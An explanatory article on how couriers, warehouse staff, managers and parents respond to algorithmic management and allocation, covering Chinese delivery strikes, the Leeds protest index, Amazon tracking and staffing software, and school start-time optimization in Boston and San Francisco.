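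Strikes are harder to prevent through software design. One manager said that "the algorithm can't fix that", although software can limit the damage. When couriers are scarce, one platform automatically removes some restaurants from the app so that customers don't place orders that nobody will deliver. The company also stops updating its code during a strike, because if an update crashed the app, newspapers might credit the strikers. A manager put the loss from one strike before Valentine's Day at "13k" and called this "peanuts".

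A program that judged strikes by lost orders would therefore recommend ignoring them. Managers worried more about the company's reputation, particularly with investors, and some platforms talk to couriers' representatives and unions. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that open strikes may win more concessions than covert tricks, even though strikes cost the platform little. They suggest that covert tricks tend to lead to tighter rules. The evidence is thin because it consists of managers describing their own willingness to talk.

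### Why some Chinese couriers strike more than others

Meituan and Ele.me, China's two main food delivery companies, used 5.7 million couriers in 2018. In *Delivering Solidarity* (2021), the sociologist Ya-Wen Lei compared two ways these companies organize the work, using fieldwork, 68 interviews and 87 cases of worker mobilization, including strikes. Couriers on what Lei calls *service platforms* have a fixed workplace, a supervisor and colleagues. Couriers on *gig platforms* have none of these, and software assigns their orders based on location and performance scores. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review's account of the research, Lei found that the gig couriers protested more, even though people who work side by side should find it easier to organize.

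Lei's explanation is "platform architecture", which Chan (2025), in *Dynamics of Platform Architecture and Labor Unrest*, also applied to the strikes by Foodpanda riders in Hong Kong in 2021 and 2022. The term covers the technological, legal and organizational sides of control. On the gig platforms, all three pushed couriers towards collective action:

- **Technological:** Software changed fees and rules without discussion or explanation, and couriers distrusted its decisions.
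- **Legal:** The contract let the company change fees and work rules unilaterally, so couriers had to mobilize to have any influence over them.
- **Organizational:** Couriers had no human manager to whom they could complain face to face.

A courier who has a supervisor can raise a problem alone and in person. When a platform is designed without that option, couriers can only put up with a change, leave or protest with others. A company that replaced supervisors with software to save on wages would probably not consider this loss when it calculated the savings.

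The protests usually started with four or five people who knew each other through social media groups and often met for dinner after work. Those who started strikes tended to earn more than other couriers and to work full time, and some had learned how to protest from factory work. They recruited about ten others to patrol the streets. The patrols attacked couriers who kept working, or damaged those couriers' scooters. Some restaurant owners, who had their own complaints about the platforms' fees, gave strikers free food. In a threshold model, the patrols lower people's thresholds for joining by making it dangerous to keep working. Turnout can therefore overstate discontent, because it may include couriers who were content with their pay.

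Several times, the companies changed how much couriers earned for a given number of deliveries, couriers protested, and the companies at least partly backed down. A forecast that assumed the new rates would last would have overestimated the savings.

Other research makes the comparison between the two kinds of platform less certain. Zhao and Luo (2023), in *The Old Conflict in the New Economy?*, did extensive fieldwork among couriers working for outsourced agencies in south China and found that outsourcing frequently triggers strikes but also largely conceals them. Liu and Friedman (2021), in *Resistance under the Radar*, describe small, quiet strikes that Ele.me couriers organized on WeChat against subcontractors. Couriers with a station and a supervisor often work for such firms. A strike at one station may end before anyone outside hears of it, whereas a strike against the platform itself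 is more visible. Some of the gap that Lei found could therefore reflect how visible the protests were rather than how often they happened. Couriers also chose which kind of platform to join, and those who prefer to work without a supervisor may be more willing to protest for other reasons.

Strike counts also depend on the authorities. China Labour Bulletin, which tracks strikes, recorded 45 by food delivery workers in 2019 but only three in 2020, according to The China Project's *In China, delivery workers struggle against a rigged system*. The pandemic explains part of the drop, and new regulations and closer official scrutiny later made organizing harder. A 2019 strike by Ele.me couriers in Shijiazhuang failed after police questioned people who had signed a petition and censors blocked the organizer's WeChat account. Ele.me did not respond, and another organizer could not afford to continue.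 Lei found that the government was fairly relaxed about small strikes by gig workers, but the Shijiazhuang strike suggests that this tolerance had limits.

Recorded strikes almost disappeared in 2020, so a model trained on these counts would estimate that couriers had become far more satisfied. In September of that year, however, media reports blamed strict delivery deadlines for frequent accidents among couriers. The platforms faced public anger over the deadlines, which became a subject of policy debate. According to a study from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation, the couriers' own voices were largely missing from the public discussion.

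### A worldwide count of protests

The largest collection of protests by platform workers is the University of Leeds's Leeds Index of Platform Labour Protest. Umney, Stuart and colleagues (2024), in *Platform Labour Unrest in a Global Perspective*, used it to analyze 1,271 protests in ride-hailing, meal delivery, grocery delivery and courier services between January 2017 and August 2020. They searched news in more than 100 languages and collected 385,364 articles from 57 countries. Software removed duplicates and irrelevant articles, and a team read and coded the remaining 2,023. The index counts strikes, log-offs and demonstrations, as well as lawsuits and formal steps such as founding a union.

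| Region | Share of all protests | Over pay | Over employment status | Over health and safety | Strikes and log-offs | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 30% | 62% | 30% | 7% | 34% | 21% |
| Asia | 27% | 75% | 6% | 14% | 52% | 2% |
| Latin America | 19% | 50% | 13% | 47% | 30% | 9% |
| North America | 16% | 60% | 37% | 15% | 27% | 38% |
| Africa | 5% | 67% | 5% | 34% | 48% | 5% |
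| Australia and New Zealand | 3% | 66% | 40% | 9% | 34% | 34% |

Pay was a cause of 63% of the protests, and a protest could have several causes. Only 6% concerned deactivation, although academic work on platforms focuses heavily on control by algorithm. But an algorithm usually sets the pay, so a protest about pay can also be about control by algorithm. Simon Joyce, a member of the Leeds team, told Arets in *How and why does the platform worker protest?* that platforms attracted drivers by promising higher earnings and kept the promise for a while, but the algorithm soon pushed rates down. Williams and Rani (2025), in *Resilience through resistance*, describe a similar sequence, in which platforms spend investors' money on incentives for workers and tighten control as they mature. As with the New Jersey police, workers' expectations may affect their reaction as much as the amount they receive.

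Employment status, which the EU's Platform Work Directive addresses, was a cause of 37% of protests in North America and 6% in Asia. Joyce points out that becoming an employee is more valuable in Europe, where it brings a right to the minimum wage, than in the many places where it does not. Causes can also change quickly. Health and safety was a cause of 11% of protests before 2020 and 53% in 2020, when the pandemic exposed couriers to infection. A forecaster would not have predicted this increase even with perfect records up to 2019.

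Umney and colleagues also found that protests over pay, hours and running costs were more likely to involve strikes and informal or grassroots groups. Protests over employment status, safety, deactivation and union representation were more closely associated with lawsuits and established unions. Informal groups took part in 80% of all protests, while unions of any kind took part in about a third. An employer that watched only for union activity would have missed most of the protests. Most protests were also small, with 11 to 99 people.

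The index does not count the workers who could have protested, so it cannot measure how likely a courier in any region was to protest. Europe may rank first because its couriers protest more, because it has more couriers or because its newspapers cover protests better. The totals also depend heavily on the sources used. Because some governments suppress news of unrest, the researchers added 160 Chinese protests from a list kept by China Labour Bulletin, nearly half the total for Asia. Few countries have an organization that keeps such a list.

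News coverage also often misses quiet tactics. A surge log-off works best if nobody outside the group hears about it, and Umney and Trappmann acknowledge in *Launching the Leeds Index of Platform Labour Protest* that online networks of workers rarely produce a newsworthy event. They also report that most strikes last less than 24 hours, but the index does not record outcomes, so a short strike could have ended because the platform gave in or because the strikers needed the money.

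The index has grown from 1,271 protests in the 2024 analysis to more than 2,000 in the most recent count, which comes from Arets's interview with the team. This increase does not establish that protest has become more frequent, because the newer total covers a longer period. Unions were involved in 30% of the more than 2,000 protests. They started about half of those protests and joined the other half later.

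### Intentions to quit and the people nobody asks

Couriers who dislike a system may leave without ever protesting. A Chinese survey tried to work out which parts of algorithmic control make them want to, and KeAi's *Online platform algorithmic control and gig workers’ turnover intention in China* (2026) summarizes the results. The researchers questioned 242 food delivery riders twice, a month apart, and separated three functions of the software:

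| What the software does | Riders' intention to quit |
|---|---|
| Restricts their behaviour | Higher |
| Tracks and evaluates them | Higher |
| Gives standardized guidance, such as real-time feedback | Lower |

The first two were associated with *relative deprivation*, the feeling of being worse off than one deserves or than comparable people are. Guidance weakened this association and also directly reduced the intention to quit. A single score for "algorithmic control" would therefore average a harmful part with a helpful one. This fits Schlund and Zitek's finding that people minded monitoring less when its purpose was to help them improve.

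However, the survey measured intentions, and riders who intend to quit may stay because they have no better offer. It also relied on riders' own descriptions of the software. A rider who already wants to leave may call an instruction a restriction when a contented colleague would call it guidance. If so, an employer that added more "guidance" might see no benefit.

Surveys like this one also miss people who have already left. Suppose 100 couriers join a platform, and 40 come to dislike its software while 60 are satisfied. Within six months, 30 of the dissatisfied couriers and 10 of the satisfied ones quit. A survey of the remaining 60 finds that only 17% dislike the software, although 40% of the original group did.

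Forum posts, by contrast, overstate how many couriers dislike the software. If half of the ten remaining critics post about it but only one in ten of the 50 satisfied couriers does, five critics and five satisfied couriers will post. A researcher who read the forum would conclude that 50% of the couriers dislike the software. Satisfied workers have little reason to write about the app, volunteer for a study of resistance or appear in a news report about a strike. Interviews with workers recruited through forums or protest groups share this bias, and conducting more of them does not remove it.

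None of these sources can establish how common the workers' tactics are. Interviews show that drivers sometimes log off together to raise surge prices, but not whether one driver in ten or one in a thousand has done so. Couriers in the Meituan records seldom declined an offer, which is a reason for caution about assuming that the tactics are widespread. Williams and Rani combine earlier research with surveys that the International Labour Organization carried out between 2017 and 2023, covering freelancers, domestic workers and beauticians as well as drivers. However, a courier may not admit in a survey to faking a GPS signal, and the surveys predate many of the platforms' countermeasures.

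The platforms have better data, because their logs contain every refusal and log-off, including those of people who later quit. A researcher could use them to check whether couriers start declining more orders before they leave. Platforms seldom give outsiders access to these logs, and Dasgupta and colleagues had difficulty even finding managers who would talk. They identified 89 current and former employees on LinkedIn and elsewhere, and 73 accepted an invitation to connect, but only nine agreed to an interview. The other eight interviewees came through personal contacts and referrals.

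## Amazon warehouses in fieldwork, injury data and internal documents

A courier who distrusts an app often has nobody to complain to. Amazon warehouse staff also work under tracking software, but a nearby manager can correct, add to or alter its records.

### How the software counts work

Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, describe the tracking from the workers' side. Over two years, Cheon followed three online communities of Amazon warehouse staff and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 US states. Every item, shelf, container and badge has a barcode. Workers scan their badges at the start of a shift, and each later scan records who handled what, where and when.

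The *rate* is the number of tasks a person completes in an hour. According to workers online, new pickers, who fetch goods from storage, must handle more than 200 items an hour, rising to 420 in peak seasons. That leaves at most 18 seconds per item normally and under nine at the peak. *Time off task* is time that passes without a scan. Workers may have to explain a gap of three to five minutes to a manager, and one worker said that more than two hours led to instant dismissal. Another said that 15-minute breaks counted against the rate. Someone with a target of 200 who took one such break in four hours would have to average 213 items an hour for the rest of the time.

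The Senate HELP Committee's investigation, *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), lists another measure, *takt time*, the time allowed for a single task. Amazon publicly denies that it imposes quotas, and the committee's staff call that denial false.

Scans record receiving, stowing, picking and packing, but not jobs such as restocking workstations, clearing empty containers and training new staff. Someone has to enter these jobs by hand, or the workers doing them appear idle. When a conveyor belt stops, the recorded productivity of the people waiting at it falls. Managers decide whether to excuse such errors. One worker whom the system had wrongly logged as on break for an hour avoided trouble because of a good relationship with management. A model trained on these records would therefore partly learn which workers get on with their managers.

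Managers have their own reasons to change the data. One of their measures is *throughput per hour*, the volume of goods divided by the total hours worked, and an interviewee said that managers "hide hours" to keep it from looking bad. For example, if 20 people handle 2,000 packages in an hour, throughput is 100 packages per hour worked. Hiding two people's hours raises it to 111 without anyone working faster.

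### Tricks that beat the tracking

The workers call their own methods "tricks".

| Trick | How it works | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a bad route | A picker whose items are far apart logs out for five minutes, and the system gives the route to someone else | The slow route lowers a colleague's rate instead |
| Virtual picking | A picker prints the barcodes for shelves and items and scans them all in one place | The scans no longer show where the picker was |
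| Batch stowing | A worker scans a book and its shelf ten times, then puts ten copies away together | The worker looks very fast, and a miscount would corrupt the stock record |
| Covering for a friend | A neighbour stows an item with the absent worker's scanner | A break looks like work |

With the first trick, a picker who swaps a route that yields 150 items an hour for one that yields 200 makes up the five lost minutes within a quarter of an hour. The warehouse gains nothing, because another picker still has to walk the slow route. Batch stowing does save time, since the worker reaches into the shelf only once.

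Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks using an idea from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who took a factory job and found that he and his colleagues had made a game of beating the quota. Winning relieved the boredom and made them work harder for their employer. Cheon and Erickson distinguish active consent-resistance, passive consent-resistance and non-consenting resistance. Virtual picking looks like a consenting form, because the worker breaks procedure to do well on Amazon's own measure. Some workers used a fake GPS position to clock in before they arrived, which doesn't help meet any Amazon target and so seems closer to the non-consenting form. Stretching a break by a few seconds while keeping up the rate probably falls between the two.

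Cheon and Erickson expect Amazon to leave most tricks alone because they help keep rates high. However, many people refused to be interviewed, often because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or suspected that Cheon worked for Amazon. The researchers also think participants may have kept quiet about tricks the company could block, so the tricks in the paper may be the more harmless ones. Even a trick that pleases management can hurt colleagues. If Amazon based its targets on recorded rates, people who stow in batches would raise the target for everyone who does not.

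The researchers found little collective action among warehouse staff, whereas some drivers log off together to raise fares. The staff rarely exchange tips in person because they work fast at separate stations, and Cheon and Erickson suggest that Amazon's efforts to stop unions may also deter them.

### Injuries and Amazon's own studies

The committee's staff reviewed injury data that Amazon had reported publicly. In 2023, Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the warehousing average. In each of the previous seven years, its workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in other companies' warehouses. The second gap is larger because the industry average includes Amazon. For example, if Amazon employed half of all warehouse workers and had 6 injuries per 100 workers, against 3.2 elsewhere, the average would be 4.6, and Amazon's rate would be 30% above the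 average but 88% above the rate elsewhere. More than two thirds of Amazon's warehouses exceeded the industry average, so a few bad sites can't explain the gap.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of speed, because other companies' warehouses may handle different goods or record injuries more or less completely. Most of the committee's other evidence comes from workers who chose to come forward. Nearly 500 shared their experiences, and its staff conducted 135 interviews. Amazon supplied 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff.

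Amazon's internal studies are more informative because the company had no reason to exaggerate the problem in them. The committee's staff describe Project Soteria as Amazon's first causal analysis of warehouse injuries. The project recommended changes to time-off policies and to how Amazon disciplined people for working too slowly. Senior managers rejected these recommendations and redirected the project towards raising productivity without increasing injuries. A separate internal team then examined the findings and blamed workers' "frailty". Amazon did approve a pilot of more frequent safety meetings for new hires.

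Project Elderwand studied how many picking repetitions endanger a worker's back. It identified an upper limit, found that workers regularly exceeded it, and proposed a way to keep them below it. Amazon declined the proposal and continued with "microbreaks", short pauses that had shown no effect on injuries to muscles and joints.

Amazon called the Senate report factually wrong and accused the committee of relying on outdated documents and unverifiable anecdotes. It also disputed Soteria's methods.

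If the committee's account is right, Amazon had an estimate of the harm and chose not to act on it, so better forecasting would not have helped. Under Soteria's original goal, workers would have kept the full benefit of a workstation that cut injuries by 10%. Under the later goal of raising productivity without increasing injuries, the company can use the same improvement to speed up the work until injuries return to their old level.

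The "frailty" explanation is hard to test by comparing fast workers with slow ones. People who get hurt tend to slow down or leave, so the workers still going fast are those whose bodies have coped. The fast group could look safe even if speed caused many of the injuries. A better test would follow the same people as their work rates change. Even if frailty explained which workers got hurt, the pace could still determine how many did.

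### Running out of people to hire

The New York Times reported in 2021 that turnover among Amazon's hourly staff was about 150% a year. Even at that rate, some people stay for years, while others leave within weeks and the company fills the same job several times.

The scheduling examples so far assign each resignation a fixed cost, which assumes that someone else will always apply. Amazon's researchers questioned that assumption in a mid-2021 internal report, which Recode published in June 2022. They warned that the company could run out of available workers for its US network by 2024. They projected that Phoenix would run out by the end of 2021 and the Inland Empire, east of Los Angeles, by the end of 2022. They estimated the pool of workers from factors such as household income and distance from Amazon's sites, rather than counting every adult as a potential employee.

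The higher the turnover, the sooner a warehouse runs out of people to hire. In a simplified example, 40,000 suitable people live near a warehouse with 4,000 staff. At 150% annual turnover, the warehouse hires 6,000 people a year and, if nobody returns, exhausts the pool in less than seven years. At 100%, the pool lasts ten years. According to Fortune (2022), returning to 2019's turnover would, by the report's calculations, give Amazon three more years.

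Amazon did not dispute the contents when Recode asked, but declined to comment on them. By then the immediate staff shortage had become a surplus. SCDigest (2022) quotes Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, telling investors that the company had "quickly transitioned from being understaffed to being overstaffed" in early 2022, as employees returned from pandemic leave. Online sales had also fallen.

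The national shortage also did not occur when predicted. *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025) puts the company's US workforce at almost 1.2 million. *Amazon Mulls Plan Automate 600K Warehouse Jobs* (SupplyChainBrain) reports that Amazon was still looking to hire 250,000 people that autumn for the holiday season.

This doesn't prove that the model was bad. The report warned what would happen if Amazon carried on as before, and the company changed several things that affected the outcome. It raised starting pay and bought more robots. Entrepreneur's *Amazon Now Employs Nearly as Many Robots as People in Its Warehouses* cites a Wall Street Journal analysis in which the average site had 670 employees, the fewest in 16 years. Documents that Nusca describes projected that robots would let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the US, although Amazon said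 the documents reflected the views of only one group in the company. The lack of a shortage could therefore mean either that the warning worked or that it was mistaken. Fortune reports that the model was 94% accurate, but that figure came from predicting where Amazon would be short of staff before one sales event in June 2021, which is much easier than predicting a national labour supply three years ahead.

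### The Staten Island vote

In April 2022, workers at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse on Staten Island, New York, voted to form a union, the first at any of its US warehouses. A 2021 New York Times investigation, carried by SHRM, had found that the software handling leave there jammed during the pandemic and sent many employees notices saying they had abandoned their jobs. The AI Incident Database includes a passage from the same investigation about an employee who wrote on the warehouse's feedback board that staff were "more than just numbers".

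The software was one of several grievances in the union campaign at JFK8. The campaign's leader, Christian Smalls, had lost his job there after organizing a walkout over Covid safety. Tracking alone cannot explain the result at JFK8, because Amazon also tracked staff at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, where a union campaign failed in 2021. Jacobin's *How Amazon Busts Unions, in Its Own Words* (2026) reports that Amazon now ranks its warehouses by the risk of labour activity.

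### The staffing software that managers switched off

In 2026, managers resisted Amazon's software. On 18 June, Business Insider reported on Full Facility Load Balancing, a program that decides how many people each part of a warehouse needs. AI Brief's *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026) explains that the program forecasts package volumes, recalculates staffing about every three minutes and recommends moving workers between jobs. The pilot focused on loading packages into outbound carts. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) adds that Amazon aimed to bring the program to all its North American fulfilment centres that have robots that year.

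Internal documents projected that the program would save nearly 7 million hours of labour and $193 million a year. The hours are equivalent to about 3,500 full-time jobs. The savings work out at about $28 an hour, so the estimate looks like hours saved multiplied by the cost of an hour's work. Unless the planners had already lowered the hours to allow for people's reactions, such an estimate counts only the program's direct effect and leaves out any loss from workers who slow down or quit, or from managers who ignore the program.

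IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's second report, published in July, describes internal documents and messages showing that some managers ignored the recommendations or asked engineers to switch the controls off. In the documents, Amazon acknowledged that some warehouses kept more staff than the program allowed, hid hours by editing time records and exploited loopholes. Soon after Amazon first tested enforcement, one warehouse manager asked for it to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later. A product manager suspended it within minutes.

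Amazon's planners concluded that good recommendations were not enough, because manual changes and old habits would weaken even the best model. They planned to track these changes more closely and then limit how far managers could depart from the software's recommendations. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes one document: "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026."

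Amazon called the premise of the July report incorrect. It said that it was testing the tools at a small number of US sites, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that the messages came from a handful of managers in a feedback channel. It also said that the quotations about enforcement came from an early planning document, that the problems were neither widespread nor ongoing, and that the projected savings were hypothetical. All of this may be true of the pilot, but it does not explain why the planners treated enforcement as their goal.

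### Better knowledge or self-protection

Some managers said that the program lacked information they had on the warehouse floor. They complained that it cut staff because of brief dips in volume and pulled people out of urgent areas. A six-minute dip, for example, is too short to justify sending someone on a five-minute walk to another area and back. One manager said that automated moves had left packages circulating through the building when they should have gone through the first time. Engineers could check these specific faults, which makes the complaints more credible than a general claim that warehouses are unpredictable.

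Another manager asked whether the program knew that Henry, who was six foot three and weighed 250 pounds, was much better at "chasing" than Henrietta, who was 67, under five feet tall and weighed less than 100 pounds. A program that treats the two as interchangeable could assign Henrietta work that injures her. The manager may also have been guessing her ability from her age and build. Managers probably have limited knowledge of individual workers too, because the industry went from about ten frontline workers per supervisor in 2012 to almost twice that in 2020, according to official figures cited by BloombergQuint.

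The other explanation is that managers were protecting their own areas. The messages show that some wanted to keep extra people to maintain productivity. Suppose that moving two workers lowers one area's output by 60 packages an hour and raises another's by 100. The warehouse handles 40 more packages an hour, but the first manager's results are worse.

Hidden hours are ambiguous evidence of self-protection, although they look like the clearest. A manager who keeps two unnecessary people has a reason to hide their hours, but so does a manager who rightly keeps two necessary people, if both are marked down for lower throughput per hour.

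The direction of the overrides would be more informative. Managers with better knowledge should reject some recommendations to take extra staff as well as some to give staff up. If managers mostly refused to give staff up but accepted extra staff, self-protection would be the better explanation. Amazon could also check whether volume recovered soon after a manager refused to release staff, and whether the refusal helped the whole warehouse or only that manager's area. The published accounts don't include such data, and each explanation is probably true of some managers.

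These accounts also contain little about the workers the program moves between tasks. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees complained that the productivity measures didn't account for switching tasks. Workers who switch several times in a shift could find it harder to meet their rates, and might respond with more tricks.

### Why overrides hide the model's accuracy

Amazon wrote in one document that it could not truly measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. When a manager overrides a recommendation, nobody can see what would have happened if the manager had followed it. If the program recommends 18 people, the manager keeps 20 and the work finishes on time, nobody can tell whether 18 would have been enough.

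Counting only the recommendations that managers followed does not solve this. Suppose the program recommends removing staff 100 times. Managers agree 60 times, and 54 of those moves go well, a success rate of 90%. Amazon's records would be the same whether managers rejected the other 40 because they foresaw trouble or only to protect their areas. In the first case, perhaps only half of the 40 would have worked, and the program's true success rate is 74%. In the second, the 40 might have done as well as the first 60, and the true rate is 90%.

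Hidden hours also corrupt the data the program learns from. In the earlier example, 20 people handled 2,000 packages but the records showed 18. A program that learned from those records would calculate that 3,000 packages need 27 people, when they need 30. The manager would then have a better reason to override it, and another reason to hide the extra staff. Amazon's planners might see this as more resistance to a sound model, even though the earlier hiding of hours had made the model less accurate. Right Link Station, another system IT之家 describes, automatically records when support staff sign in, which could make hours harder to hide.

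Enforcing every recommendation would produce cleaner data, but the warehouse would suffer from the program's mistakes in the meantime. Amazon could instead enforce recommendations at randomly chosen warehouses and compare their output, overtime, injuries and turnover with those of other warehouses. Choosing warehouses at random would work better than choosing hours, because packages delayed in one hour become extra work in the next. Amazon's goals for 2026 include reducing the number of overrides, but that would not be a good measure of success, because the number would also fall if managers gave up or the company took away their ability to object.

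Amazon handles disagreement differently in a separate tool for weekly planning at its sort centres. According to AWS, the company's cloud-computing arm, the tool calculates 31 inputs, including attendance and how many people leave. Site managers can propose changes to these. Small changes go through automatically, and regional managers review larger ones after seeing their projected effect. The system records the old value, the new value and the reason for each change. If Amazon kept a similar log for the three-minute program, it could learn which objections tend to be right, as long as managers felt safe giving their real reasons.

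## Public allocation algorithms that met protest

In 2017, protests by parents led Boston to drop a school timetable that an algorithm had produced. Parents can't ask engineers to switch off such an algorithm, as some of Amazon's managers did with the staffing software, but they can sign petitions, fill public meetings and vote. Four years later, two of the researchers who had worked on Boston's timetable used a different method to help San Francisco change its school start times, and that change went ahead.

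### Boston's objectives and constraints

Boston's 125 public schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30 so that one bus could serve up to three schools each morning. Most of these times dated from 1990, and the city never carried out its plan to rotate them every five years. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) reports that about 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although teenagers' body clocks make it hard for them to fall asleep early. Elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later than those in poorer ones.

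In 2017 the research team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won the school district's contest for bus-planning software. Their program found routes that needed 530 buses instead of 650. To smooth the transition, the district removed just 50 in the first year, which saved almost $5 million. The average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

The team then extended the model to start times. The program tries to make this total as small as possible:

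Σ *a*(school, its time) + Σ *b*(two schools, their times)

The first sum deals with schools one at a time and might add a penalty for every high school that starts before 8:00. The second deals with pairs of schools and is lower when the same bus can easily serve both. A bus that drops pupils at one school at 7:30 may be able to reach another by 8:30 but not by 7:45. Checking every combination of start times would take far too long, so the program picks a few schools at random, finds their best start times while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until it stops finding improvements.

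The district chose the goals. It wanted more high school students to start after 8:00, fewer elementary pupils to finish after 4:00, better times for schools with many special-needs pupils, and lower bus costs, all distributed equitably. There were also specific constraints. For example, large neighbouring high schools could not finish at the same time because crowds at nearby transit stops might be unsafe.

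Ellen Goodman, a law professor, reports in The Regulatory Review that another candidate goal, "minimizing overall change in the system", was not chosen. The model could easily have included it, since Bertsimas and colleagues explain in their appendix how to add a penalty whenever a school's new time differs from its current one. Without that penalty, moving a school by more than two hours did not in itself worsen a schedule's score.

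The listed goals included the cost of buses but also left out what families would pay for childcare. Suppose that changing the start time of a school with 300 pupils saves one bus. Based on the average saving from the 50 buses that Boston removed, the district would save about $100,000 a year. After-school care at one Boston elementary school cost $325 a month per child, according to *5 questions about Boston’s plan to change school start times, answered* (2017). If 31 of the 300 children newly needed that care for a ten-month school year, their families would pay slightly more than the district saved. Many families already paid for care and would have needed only extra hours, so the break-even number is probably higher.

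### What Boston asked and what families found out

Boston Public Schools said in a 2017 slide presentation, *Adjusting School Start Times*, that it had engaged about 20,000 people. About half of that total was website views. The rest included 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff who answered a survey, 1,660 people who sent comments online, and about 400 who came to meetings.

The survey asked people how much they liked each possible start time, on a scale from 1 to 7. Times between 8:00 and 8:30 were the most popular, but at one large elementary school every time had at least one parent who liked it and one who disliked it. The district reasonably concluded that no timetable would please everyone. But the survey didn't measure how hard it would be for people to change times. A parent might have no strong preference between 7:30 and 9:30 but have a job and a childminder arranged around 9:30.

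When the School Committee unanimously approved the new policy on 6 December 2017, the timetable wasn't finished, so nobody had been able to comment on it. adamg (2017) wrote the next morning, in *Many Boston high-school students will get to sleep in a bit later*, that members of the MIT team were supposed to work overnight to get the schedules ready for release.

Families then learned that 84% of schools would change their times. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* gives the median change as one hour, but 17 elementary schools would shift by two hours or more. The Dorchester Reporter (2017) quoted a single mother at a public meeting. Her five-year-old daughter's school would start at 7:15 instead of 9:30, so the girl would have to wake at 5:00. School would finish at 1:15, leaving nearly five hours of care to pay for. At the Henderson Inclusion School,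 where about 42% of pupils have special needs, classes would start at 7:15 instead of 8:30. The district had promised exceptions for schools with many medically fragile or autistic pupils, according to the Dorchester Reporter's *Parents are pushing back on rescheduled school start times*. Officials replied that the early buses were more reliable.

Nearly 9,000 people signed a petition, and public meetings drew around 100 people each. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the timetable on 22 December, 16 days after the vote. In his letter, printed in *Read Boston superintendent's letter* (2017), he conceded "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The district had expected some backlash, but it left disruption out of the algorithm's objective and badly underestimated how people would react.

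### Equal shares of early starts

The old timetable was unfair to Black and Latino children, and Chang defended the new one as more equal. WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) gives the figures for elementary pupils.

| Elementary pupils starting before 8:00 | Old timetable | Proposed timetable |
|---|---|---|
| White | 10% | just under half |
| Black | 31% | just under half |
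| Latino | 27% | just under half |

The plan would have nearly closed the gap by giving more children in every group an early start. White families stood to lose most, but Black elementary pupils would also have been more likely to start before 8:00 than under the timetable that Chang called unfair.

Goodman's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process*, in The Regulatory Review, describes the plan more favourably. Under the old timetable, 39% of white students started at the popular times between 8:00 and 9:00, and the share was lower in other groups. The plan would have raised it to around 54% in every major group. Yet *BPS’s Office of Equity statement on start times*, from the parents' group QUEST, says that all groups would lose these starts. Both accounts can be right if Goodman's figures cover all ages, since the high schools were moving to later times. Lawyers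 for Civil Rights' *Joint Statement on Boston Public Schools’ Proposed Bell Times* supports this explanation, saying that more than two thirds of Black and Latino elementary pupils would have started before 8:00 or after 9:00.

That statement, which the Boston branch of the NAACP also signed, objected to the district's idea of fairness too. Parents of colour more often have low-wage jobs with inflexible hours, so the same early finish can be harder for them to manage. Distributing start times equally can therefore put more hardship on their families. The algorithm could not have settled this disagreement, because people first had to decide whether to equalize start times or hardship.

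### San Francisco's many good schedules

California passed a law in 2019 that barred middle schools from starting before 8:00 and high schools from starting before 8:30. San Francisco had to comply by autumn 2022. In December 2020 its school district contacted Arthur Delarue, who had worked on the Boston plan with Sébastien Martin. Delarue and Martin worked with Zhen Lian on a method called *interactive optimization*, in which officials repeatedly change their requirements and see what the optimizer produces.

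According to UVA Darden, Delarue's business school, the Boston program took about 30 minutes to produce a schedule. For San Francisco, the researchers used a much simpler estimate of bus costs, which was less exact but gave a schedule in tens of seconds. They narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand that would not wreck the transport budget. Officials then ticked boxes in a Google spreadsheet to set constraints, and the tool generated the best schedules that met them. If officials disliked the result, they could change the constraints and try again.

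This works because many schedules cost almost the same. Suppose the cheapest schedule needs 200 buses and the district can afford 204. There may be thousands of schedules within that limit, and they can differ greatly in which schools start early. If a program reports only the 200-bus schedule, the district saves four buses, but officials don't get to choose among the others. If they can explore the whole set, they can use the four extra buses for something they care about. San Francisco used some of this freedom to line up the finishing times of nearby elementary schools so that teachers could train together.

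Speed also changed who could ask questions. If officials must send each request to researchers and wait a week for an answer, 15 requests take about three and a half months, and officials will probably stop asking about details. The researchers concluded from their mathematical model of the two teams that reducing how much each team waits for the other matters more than making either team faster.

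Officials also discover what they want by seeing proposals. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, tested this with language models playing principals, parents and other stakeholders in a simplified version of San Francisco's school scheduling problem, with ten schools. Each simulated stakeholder had a hidden numerical measure of how good a schedule was. After a conversation with an optimization program, 65% got the best possible schedule by their own measure, compared with 17% after a single exchange in which they tried to mention everything relevant. The simulation involved one stakeholder at a time, so it shows that conversation helps to find out what someone wants, but not that it helps people who want different things to agree.

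*Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, the main paper on the San Francisco project, reports that the district updated the schedules of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved over $5 million a year. According to the district's page (SFUSD), three schools were not due to move to their new 9:30 start until autumn 2022.

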